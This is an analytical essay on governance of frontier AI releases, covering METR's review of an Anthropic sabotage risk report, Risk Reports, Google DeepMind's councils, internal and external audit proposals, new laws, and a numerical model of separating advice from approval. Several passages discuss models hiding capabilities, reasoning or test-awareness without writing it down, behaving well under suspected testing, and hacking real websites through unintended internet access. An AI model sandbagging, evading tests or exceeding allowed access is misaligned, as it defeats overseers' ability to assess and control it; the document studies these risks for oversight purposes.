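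Anthropic had also argued that a model with bad intentions would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because staff would then give it less to do, but METR thought that such a model might reasonably hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Opus 4 often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic relied partly on the model's inability to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR pointed out that a model might be able to reason in a simple way about a bad goal, or about whether it was being tested, without writing anything down. This made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion, but it still agreed with it.

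These comments had some effect. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. A few of the remaining issues were new, so the difference is not an exact count of what Anthropic fixed. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also restored to the public version some information it had cut about how it compared Opus 4 with other models.

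Most of the edits to the report clarified what the situation had been and did not add safeguards, according to Anthropic (2025). But Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led them to revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and supported training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect its thinking more faithfully. They did not accept every criticism, and published the report with some disagreements unresolved.

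Dissent was unusually easy in this case. Opus 4 had been on sale since May 2025, the main draft of the report was not ready until 20 August, and Anthropic's policy did not yet require the report. Nobody had to delay a launch because of what the reviewers wrote. A reviewer whose objection would delay a launch by a month might word it more gently.

The reviewers were also judging some of their own suggestions, because they had worked with the authors through several rounds of revision.

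METR later gave readers a simple way to check for this. When it examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommended the original to readers and explained in an appendix how the two differed.

METR has continued to disagree with Anthropic about some of the evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found weak reasoning in several places. Its main concern was that the model might recognise when it was being tested. The Stress-Testing team also reviewed this report, and Anthropic gave METR a draft of the team's review.

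### What the August 2026 report revealed

In its next Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards. The filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon were off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

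The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, while Anthropic wrote other risk assessments and had people review them. Reviewers who work from a document can test whether its argument is coherent, but they are less likely to discover that nobody switched on a working filter for one group of users. Someone who had helped set up the contractors' platform might have known where to look.

thezvi was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but now thinks they are valuable, partly because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing facts that it could have kept to itself. He is less impressed by the company's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model. During some of its tests, models had access to the internet that nobody had intended and hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only when it looked back through its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

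The Trust's new power to request an outside review has no effect until the Trust uses it. The Trust did not request one for the August report. It may have been satisfied with what it saw, but thezvi would have asked for one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an unusual section in which Claude comments on the assessment of whether models like Claude are dangerous. This is an extreme form of self-review, so a favourable comment would be worth very little. A critical comment is more informative, because it would not help a model look safe. According to thezvi, Claude did raise a concern about the company's evidence, saying that training may improve a model's test results without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

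### The steps announced in November 2026

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and announced steps that Anthropic was already taking. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

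Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve future ones.

It is not clear who made these decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes only that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard before training. News reports attribute the 14-day wait to Anthropic as a company. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer could have taken all three steps themselves. It isn't public whether the officer proposed any of them, or whether the board or the Trust had a say.

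The policy probably did not require the training delay. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead has two conditions. It may have met the first, because it had said on 10 November that it had reached the threshold for automated research. But the second is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Amodei wrote that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart.

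A voluntary delay is easier to reverse than a rule. To make the 14-day wait part of the policy, Amodei and the officer would need approval from the board, which would first have to consult the Trust. To drop the wait after that, they would have to go back to the board and publish the change. While the wait is only a practice, they may be able to end it with much less notice.

The wait gives people time to notice a problem before a faulty model can affect its successors. Suppose a new model seriously misbehaves once in every 10,000 tasks, and staff give it 1,000 other tasks a day. The chance of at least one such failure is about 18 per cent in the first two days and about 75 per cent in 14 days (1 − 0.9999^14,000). But somebody has to monitor the model, and one that behaves well when it suspects a test might reveal no problem in that time. The company also needs a reviewer who can extend the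 wait if the evidence is unclear on the last day.

These steps show that Anthropic's chief executive is willing to slow down, but an officer's independence matters most when the chief executive is unwilling. The steps also seem to have cost the company less than one might expect. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is at least possible for an executive who owns shares to order a delay without losing money that day.

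Nolan also reports growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety campaigners and researchers, whom it once considered its closest allies. Many of them want a complete stop to AI development. Amodei answers that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely. That promise also depends on who at the company decides whether it can.

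### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind described two main councils in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the laboratory's work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the extreme risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures. Google's 2026 reorganisation moved a responsibility team out of the laboratory, which may have changed who prepares evidence for these councils or who sits on them.

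Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework corresponds to Anthropic's policy. It sets levels at which a model's abilities could become severely harmful without better safeguards, and staff run early-warning tests to detect when a model is close to one. Under the February 2025 version, a model that triggers a warning needs a response plan, which a suitable governance body must approve. If the model reaches one of the levels, Google can make it generally available only after such a body has found its safety case adequate. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

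Google listed the two councils and a company-wide compliance council as examples of suitable bodies. It did not say which one decides when they disagree, so an employee with a doubt about a model might not know whom to convince.

The councils make decisions as well as giving advice. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about one of Google's 2025 models, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed early assessments of the model and gave its developers feedback. It later reviewed the final safety test results and decided to release the model, so it had the strongest kind of dual role.

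A council of senior people giving general feedback has less risk of self-review than an engineer who designed a filter, but like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, it may judge a safeguard that it asked for. A chief operating officer also has a company to run, and may have good reasons unrelated to safety to care about a launch date.

Google has a good safeguard one step earlier. Staff outside the development team run the final safety tests and keep the questions secret from the developers, who learn only the general findings. With this safeguard, the engineer in the invented release could not have tuned her filter to the test questions, even by accident.

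Google has faced criticism for publishing its test results late. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including some by outside testers. Both accounts may be accurate, since a review council could have seen all the test results in March, before the public saw any.

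### Named people or a council

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and other employees and some outsiders criticise it | Safety staff run the tests, and the AGI Safety Council recommends safety measures |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A council. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was the Responsibility and Safety Council |
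| Who can override | Board and Trust approval is needed if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks. There is no stated procedure if the two executives disagree | The 2025 framework has no stated procedure for overruling a council |
| What the public sees | Risk Reports with some passages removed, and some of the reviews | Model cards and summaries of test results, without the council's reasoning |

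If a decision turns out badly at Anthropic, the board knows which two people to ask about it. That gives both of them a reason to be careful, but both are executives, and one is the other's superior or close colleague. At Google DeepMind, a council member who has doubts may find allies on the council. The member may also keep quiet because everyone else seems content, and then nobody outside the council would know about the doubts.

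Anthropic does more to ensure that criticism of an assessment reaches the board and sometimes the public, but the result under review could still come from the builders' own test. Google's secret test questions do more to make the test fair, but a tester who finds a serious fault might never learn why the council decided to release the model anyway.

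## Proposals and laws that add an auditor to AI companies

Most of the people who approve releases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are executives, and the companies' boards depend heavily on what those executives tell them. Bank boards have the same problem, and one of their remedies is a team of internal auditors who report to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI companies should have such a team too. When he revised the article in 2024, none of the leading developers seemed to have one.

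### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Directors usually work part-time, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear. In Schuett's plan, a chief risk officer would tell the board how much risk the company is taking, and a chief auditor would tell the board how far to trust that report.

The auditors would spend much of their time on the company's model tests, which can mislead a board. Staff may never have tested for a particular ability, or a model may behave differently once customers use it. The people who built a model may have tested it themselves and played down a bad result. A future model might even hide what it can do. Auditors could ask how staff chose their tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge a convenient interpretation. In the invented release, an auditor at the May meeting could have asked why the engineer had rerun the same 200 tasks.

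Schuett also wants auditors to check whether staff are really applying the company's own safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements. Pausing work on a model is so expensive that the people involved have a strong reason to decide that their safeguards are good enough. The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents.

He also suggests employees could take their concerns to the auditors, though he admits auditors don't typically do this job. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire her if she says so. An auditor could take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

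Schuett accepts that auditors would slow down releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. But a rushed release can be expensive too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

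He also worries that senior managers would find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He recommends that companies both teach auditors about AI and teach AI specialists to audit. No standard method exists yet for auditing a frontier AI company, so even a well-trained team would have to invent much of its own.

The experiments on audit committees also suggest that AI auditors who could report directly to the board might be nervous about doing so. They might play down risks, as the auditors in Norman and colleagues' study did.

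Better information also does not give a board more power. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and some of them then had to resign when staff and the public objected. Schuett calls this a cautionary example but concedes it is hard to tell what an internal auditor would have changed. Even with better evidence for their decision, those directors might still have had to resign.

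### How to build the team

Schuett left open what the auditors would do from day to day, a gap that Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) try to fill in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Their chief auditor would propose a yearly plan for the board to approve. To write the plan, the auditors would rank the company's risks, work out how each one could lead to harm, and decide which safeguards along that path most needed checking.

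For the risk that somebody uses a model for a devastating cyberattack, the auditors might look at the company's tests of the model's hacking ability, the filter that blocks harmful answers, the monitoring of customers after release, and how managers decided to release the model. In the sample plan, the hacking tests and the filter each get 100 days of audit work, and the company's response to incidents gets 80.

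Before a release, the auditors could check that staff had tested the same version that was about to go out. They could read the full reports of hired attackers, including the tricks that worked, and see whether staff had fixed the cause or only blocked those tricks. They could also look for earlier releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections, and for any decision that the safety framework had stopped or changed.

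Gomez and colleagues want auditors to look at the model, the systems around it and the people who make the decisions, because a company can do well on one and badly on another. In 2017, Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had written procedures for managing risk, but its staff failed to patch known weaknesses in its software, and hackers used them. An auditor who had read only the procedures might have missed this failure.

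Audits are harder to time at an AI company than at most others. Auditors usually review a high-risk area once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days. At that rate a company releases about three models a year, and an annual audit of how it tests them would directly examine only one. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for slow-moving matters such as who may approve a release, quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks on systems that change every day.

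On staffing, they lean towards a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The specialists would add expertise and some credibility, and the company could keep its most sensitive material with its own employees. A company can change the mix of inside and outside staff as it grows. The British bank Monzo was outsourcing all of its internal audit work in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

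Auditors normally expect to see whatever they ask for. At an AI company, that could include a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine such material on computers with no outside connection, or only for a limited time. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models.

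They would be less cautious about interviews and records of incidents, even though these can embarrass a company. An auditor can read a policy to confirm that a rule exists, but has to talk to people to find out whether anyone follows it.

### Whether these auditors could also advise

Neither proposal would let auditors decide whether to release a model, so both keep assurance separate from approval. They provide much less guidance on auditors who advise.

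Schuett says internal auditors give the board both assurance and advice, but he sets no rule for auditors who advise the people they audit. Some of the jobs he gives them come close to such advising. An auditor who persuades staff to read a test result differently helps shape the company's assessment, so if she later audits that assessment, she is partly reviewing her own opinion. Schuett also suggests that auditors with the right skills could test models for deception themselves. If managers then relied on those tests to approve a release, someone else would have to check the tests.

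Gomez and colleagues say that an employee who moves from a safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing safeguards they recently helped design. They also warn of a conflict of interest when an outside firm sells consulting or software to a company it audits.

They do not cover the most common way auditors give advice, which is to recommend a fix. In their sample report, the auditors find that the company deleted records of an incident before anyone could investigate it, and they recommend keeping records of suspicious conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Auditors are supposed to confirm later that managers have dealt with each finding. If an attack is then not discovered for four months, the auditors have to decide whether the 90 days they recommended was too short.

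Both proposals draw on the IIA's Standards, so an AI company could adopt the IIA's rules here. But those rules set no waiting period between advising on something and auditing it, and they let the chief auditor choose a suitable reviewer. In a new team of six, perhaps one person would understand the filters well enough to advise on or audit them. The chief auditor would often have to choose between the person who gave the advice and someone who did not understand the filters.

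A second difficulty arises if releases have to wait for the audit. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a model itself to cause the most delay, because they can hold up its release, which makes the auditor a gatekeeper. A product manager with a launch on Thursday will want to know on Monday what would satisfy the auditor. If the auditor tells him, she is giving advice and will have to judge the result three days later.

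### Auditors from outside the company

An outside firm could do the auditing instead, or check the inside team's work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside auditors who would see confidential information, check companies' safety claims, and publish at least a summary of their findings. In their view, internal auditors have some independence from product teams, but too little to give outsiders credible assurance.

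They also propose four AI Assurance Levels that auditors would use to state how much confidence an audit justifies. Their estimates of cost and timing below date from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
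| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records of decisions and interviewing staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Stay for several years, with access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
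| 4, very high | Monitor continuously, inspect without notice and check the hardware for tampering | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon.

In the invented release, a level 1 auditor could run 3,000 new tasks and find out whether the model met the company's standard on deletions, but might never think to test whether the model overwrote files with empty ones. A level 2 auditor could interview the safety engineer who knew about that gap, switch off her filter to see what the model did without it, and read the vice president's reasons for approving the release. One sample conclusion for this level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", so a level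 2 audit would cover approvals, which would otherwise go unaudited at a company with a powerful safety team.

The highest level comes from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think this level could eventually help the United States and China check each other's promises about AI. A company would not need it to confirm that its vice president had read the safety report.

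Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but they also stand to gain if companies adopt the idea.

### What outsiders gain and lose

Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their work or sign off early because a deadline is near. Outside auditors can refuse more easily because they don't depend on the head of product for promotion or have to keep working alongside the builders. Auditors who visit several companies can also notice when one skips a test that the others all run.

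Outside auditors depend on the company for information. Gomez and colleagues point out that outside firms know little about a company's particular systems or safety culture, so they find it harder than insiders do to tell whether a safeguard works in practice. The company also has to share more secrets with them.

Working for a different firm does not make someone neutral, as the Big Four auditors in Ahlawat and Lowe's experiment showed. One reason may be who pays them. Groups that assess AI models get most of their money from charitable donors and from the AI companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues want the fee to be the same whatever the auditor finds, but they recognise that this is not enough. An auditor may still hope the company will hire them again, or worry that it will not give them early access to the next model.

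Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers, and the whole industry through a levy. They see insurers as natural candidates because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI, and an insurer has little reason to pay for an audit of a risk it has excluded. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

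The small number of AI companies makes auditor independence harder. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees may threaten the auditor's independence. If ten AI companies paid equal fees and were split evenly between two specialist audit firms, each firm would get 20 per cent of its fees from each of its five clients. It would need at least seven such clients to bring each one's share below 15 per cent.

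Brundage and colleagues note that audit firms could reduce this dependence by taking on other kinds of work. Consulting for AI companies would bring back the dual role, however. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls combining them "a serious case of conflict of interest". A firm could work for hospitals or banks instead, but a small group that specialises in testing whether models deceive people may have little to sell them.

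An audit firm that sells no consulting would still give some advice, because audit reports in the proposal include recommendations. The company can fix problems before the auditor publishes, so an auditor who returns to check a fix may be judging their own suggestion. Auditors can limit this by describing the fault and leaving the remedy to the company. For example, an auditor can report that the filter ignores overwriting, show a case of it, and let the builders decide how to change it. The builders get less help, but the auditor avoids reviewing their own design.

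The same shortage of people makes it hard to find individual auditors without ties to the company. Probably only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI at specialist groups and government institutes, and many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company. Others on the audit could hold shares if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently worked for the company could help with a narrow technical question, so the audit would have some inside knowledge, but somebody else would write the conclusion.

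### What the EU, Illinois and the White House ask for

Since 2025, governments have begun to ask for some of this. The European Commission describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies can comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

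The Code's safety section applies only to companies that make the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be five to 15 such companies, according to their statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before putting a model on the market, each company has to assess the most serious risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it has to improve its safeguards and assess the risks again.

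The company also has to divide responsibility for these risks into four parts, which correspond to the Three Lines Model with a board above it. The board, or a similar body, has oversight. The executives who run research and products have ownership, meaning they manage the risks their work creates. Somebody such as a chief risk officer provides support and monitoring by helping those executives and checking what they do. Somebody such as a chief auditor gives the board assurance about whether all this works.

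The Code keeps assurance separate from the other jobs, but it lets the same person advise on a release and approve it. One way to satisfy the Code is to give support and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development, so that the adviser has no launch of their own to worry about. That executive, such as a head of safety, could still suggest a filter, monitor how well it works and then vote to release the model, as long as somebody else gave the board assurance.

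It also lets a company choose between inside and outside auditors. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company must write down who is responsible for assurance and make sure the results reach the board. Brundage and colleagues add that companies that have signed the Code must get independent outside evaluations of their models if they can find qualified evaluators. That could be a large exception because there are so few of them.

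Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, goes further on outside audits. It is the first in any US state to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

An annual audit is too infrequent to serve as approval of each release. The auditor could review how managers made their release decisions, and managers who expect this may write down better reasons. But a company could be audited every year and still let the same team advise on a model and approve it.

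The White House has set the nearest deadline. On 3 December 2026 it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These steps carry out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

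Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. An auditor who starts in December may at first have little except the company's own rules to check it against. A company may also choose an auditor in a hurry and then be reluctant to switch to another.

Having both an internal team and an outside auditor is close to what Schuett and Brundage et al. want. But if the internal team suggests safeguards and also decides whether they are good enough for a release, the company has formalised the dual role and hired an auditor to monitor it. The auditor would then be most useful if the contract allowed them to examine the team's approvals as well as the model.

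### A power to stop that someone has used

None of these auditors could stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI governance has too many people who can warn and too few who can stop anything. It calls for each company to explain publicly who can halt a model's training or release, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when the two disagree.

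They would accept an answer only if it named the person who owns the decision, gave the date the arrangement began, and included a figure that somebody else could check, ideally the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The power to stop must also have been used, or tested in front of an independent observer. If neither has happened, the company should say so, and they would treat the power as an unproven claim.

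OpenAI partly met this test when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because somebody used a power to stop a release, but the public does not know who. Its board committee's power to delay a release would fail the test unless OpenAI could show that the committee had used or tried it. Anthropic names the two people who decide, and it has delayed a training run. But both are executives, so the delay does not show that anyone could stop Anthropic against its chief executive's wishes. Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no AI company that had described how an outsider could stop anything.

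A company could test a hold without waiting for a dangerous model. A reviewer could put a hold on a minor update, with only the board and an outside observer knowing that it is a test. The observer could see whether the update stopped, how long that took, and whether anyone tried to bypass the reviewer. A day's delay would be worthwhile if the test revealed that the release software lets updates through despite a hold.

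The test would show that the hold worked, but not that the reviewer would use it the night before a major launch. A record of small interventions wouldn't show that either. The Swiss financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse for years but never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues eventually want an outside supervisor at each company, with an employee's access and the authority to halt certain actions. They take this idea from banking, where supervisors work inside a bank that cannot stop their pay. All the companies would contribute to a common fund run by an independent body. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company would give them the access but, in Rosenbacke and colleagues' view, not the authority.

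A supervisor with that authority would be a gatekeeper and would have the same difficulty giving advice as a safety team that can veto a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone to review the supervisor's decisions, including decisions not to act, and admit that every added reviewer would need checking too. They disclose that three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions.

The arrangement would begin as a contract, and a company could withdraw from it just when stopping a release would cost the most, so its proposers think it will eventually need a law. Until then, the board is best placed to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. An auditor's report will not stop a release unless the directors are willing to act on it, and they could find out how quickly they can act by taking part in the test on that Tuesday.

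## Three ways to divide advice and approval, compared with numbers

Suppose a company plans 100 releases, and ten of them would reach customers with a serious fault if nobody stepped in. The company could hire a gatekeeper who reviews every release and never advises the builders, have one team both advise and approve, or have one team advise and another approve. A short calculation shows what the choice depends on, but its numbers are all invented, so it can't show which arrangement is best for a real company.

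Let *F* be the number of releases that would have a serious fault. Advice removes a share *a* of these faults before the review. The gatekeeper detects a share *d* of the faults that are left and puts those releases on hold. Executives override a share *o* of those holds. The number of faulty releases that reach customers is then

*F*(1 − *a*)(1 − *d*(1 − *o*))

The first bracket is the share of faults left after the advice. The gatekeeper catches a share *d* of these, but after overrides only *d*(1 − *o*) stay on hold, and the rest are released. With *F* = 10 and no overrides, the three arrangements compare as follows.

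| Arrangement | *a* | *d* | Faulty releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper who never advises | 0 | 0.8 | 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2 |
| One team in both roles | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 |
| Two separate teams | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 |

"Detects" here means the gatekeeper finds the fault and treats it as serious enough to hold the release. The dual-role team has a lower *d* because the experiments on internal auditors suggest that people go easier on faults in their own advice. The size of the drop, from 0.8 to 0.6, is a guess.

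### How much bias good advice can make up for

A team that both advises and approves lets through 10 × 0.5 × (1 − *d*) faults, and a gatekeeper who never advises lets through two. The first lets through fewer when 5(1 − *d*) is less than 2, so its *d* must be above 0.6.

That break-even point depends heavily on how many faults the advice removes. If advice removed only 20 per cent of the faults, the dual-role team would need a *d* above 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so it could lose only five percentage points to bias. If advice removed 80 per cent, the break-even would be zero, and the team would match the pure gatekeeper even if it approved everything. A company therefore needs more than evidence that a dual role biases people to justify ending it.

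It is harder for the dual role to outperform two separate teams. Both arrangements include advice, so if the advice is equally good, the dual role does better only if its holds stop a larger share of the remaining faults.

### When separation loses its advantage

A separate gatekeeper may know less about the model. If that lowers *d* from 0.8 to 0.5, two separate teams let through 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 faults, more than either of the other arrangements. How far *d* falls depends partly on what the builders share with the gatekeeper. For METR's outside review of Anthropic's sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. A reviewer with only the published report would have had much less information.

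Overrides can also cancel the separate gatekeeper's advantage. If executives override a quarter of its holds, the share of faults it stops falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and two faults get through. That is the same number as the dual-role team lets through if nobody overrides it. If executives override a quarter of the dual-role team's holds too, it lets through 2.75. The comparison therefore depends on whether executives treat the two kinds of gatekeeper differently. They might take a hold more seriously from people who spent months trying to get the model released.

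Only overrides of justified holds count towards *o*. Suppose a gatekeeper holds 12 releases, four with a serious fault and eight sound, and executives override the holds on six of the sound ones. They have overridden half of the holds, but none of the six releases had a serious fault.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

The formula multiplies the share of faults that advice misses by the share that the gatekeeper misses. This is right only if the faults left after the advice are no harder for the gatekeeper to catch than the ones the advice removed, and they often are harder.

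Suppose six of the ten faults are easy to catch and four are hard. The gatekeeper catches every easy fault and half of the hard ones, so *d* is 0.8 without advice. Now suppose advice removes five of the easy faults. The gatekeeper catches the remaining easy fault and two of the hard ones. Two faults get through, the same number as without advice, although the formula predicts only one. The advice still prevents five holds.

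*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that, in general, the chance that two checks both miss a fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across faults. The covariance is positive when the same faults tend to be hard for both checks. Doing the same kind of check twice always gives a positive covariance unless every fault is equally hard to find. Two different checks can have a negative covariance, which makes the chance that both miss a fault lower than the product.

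They illustrated this with an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Some students read the code and missed 43 per cent of the faults on average, and others tested the programs and missed 48 per cent. One fault was missed by 15 per cent of the readers but 94 per cent of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a reader followed by a tester would miss 18.9 per cent of the faults, compared with 20.6 per cent if the two checks were independent. Two readers would miss 24.4 per cent and two testers 30.6 per cent. A company that separates its teams but gives them the same methods may therefore gain less than one that also has them use different methods.

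Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same things. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is still 10 per cent.

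### Sharing the gatekeeper's tests

An advisor who gives developers the tests used to approve a release can make those tests less informative. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an invented example. Of 100 AIs that a developer might train, ten would have the goals the developer wants. A test passes nine of those ten and nine of the other 90. If the developer saves the test for the end, an AI that passes has a 50 per cent chance of having the right goals. If the developer trains the AI to pass and the test is easy to get around, the chance probably falls back to 10 per cent, because training mostly teaches AIs with the wrong goals to pass.

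A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test may also produce more good AIs. If training raised their share from 10 to 60 per cent but made the test worthless, an AI that passed would have a 60 per cent chance of being good, which is better than 50. This is the same trade-off as between *a* and *d*. The reply also points out that a developer can discard only so many training runs. In the example, only 18 of the 100 AIs would pass a test saved for the end, so the developer would discard between four and five on average before finding one that passed.

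A company could try to get both benefits by letting the advisor use one set of tests and reserving a second, secret set for the gatekeeper. The secret set protects *d* only if it covers different weaknesses. If both sets consist of tasks in which the model might delete a file, both may miss that it overwrites files with empty ones.

### Rare faults and needless holds

Good advice may also lower *d* by making faults rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments where people search images for a target, the share of targets they miss can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because targets become less common. This happens mainly because people start to demand more evidence before they report a target. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. However, the experiments usually compare rare targets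 with ones that appear about half the time, so they don't show what would happen if faults fell from ten releases in 100 to five. Reviewing a model for weeks is also very different from looking at an X-ray for a few seconds.

The formula does not include the harm from holding a sound release. Suppose the gatekeeper wrongly holds 10 per cent of sound releases. Without advice, it makes eight justified holds and nine needless ones. With a separate team giving advice, it makes four justified holds and between nine and ten needless ones, so the share of holds that are needless rises from about 53 to 70 per cent. The gatekeeper is working as well as before, but executives may conclude that it is too cautious and override it more often.

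A team that both advises and approves may make fewer needless holds because it knows which odd results are harmless. If it wrongly held 4 per cent of sound releases, the company would avoid between five and six needless holds, or about 11 weeks of delay at two weeks each, but would let through one additional serious fault. Preventing a fault that could help someone make a weapon is clearly worth the delay. For a fault that loses customers' files, the answer might depend on how many customers would be affected.

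Separate teams also need more experts. If a company has six people who understand its models well and splits them between the two teams, each team may do its job a little worse. If *a* fell to 0.4 and *d* to 0.65, two separate teams would let through 10 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 2.1 faults, slightly more than the dual-role team would.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

A company can estimate *d* by planting faults and counting how many the gatekeeper catches. In the invented release, someone outside both teams could prepare a copy of the review folder in which one task's log shows the model overwriting a file, but the summary lists no problems. The reviewer passes only by holding the release. The company should also include folders with no planted fault, to count needless holds, and make sure that no planted fault can reach a customer.

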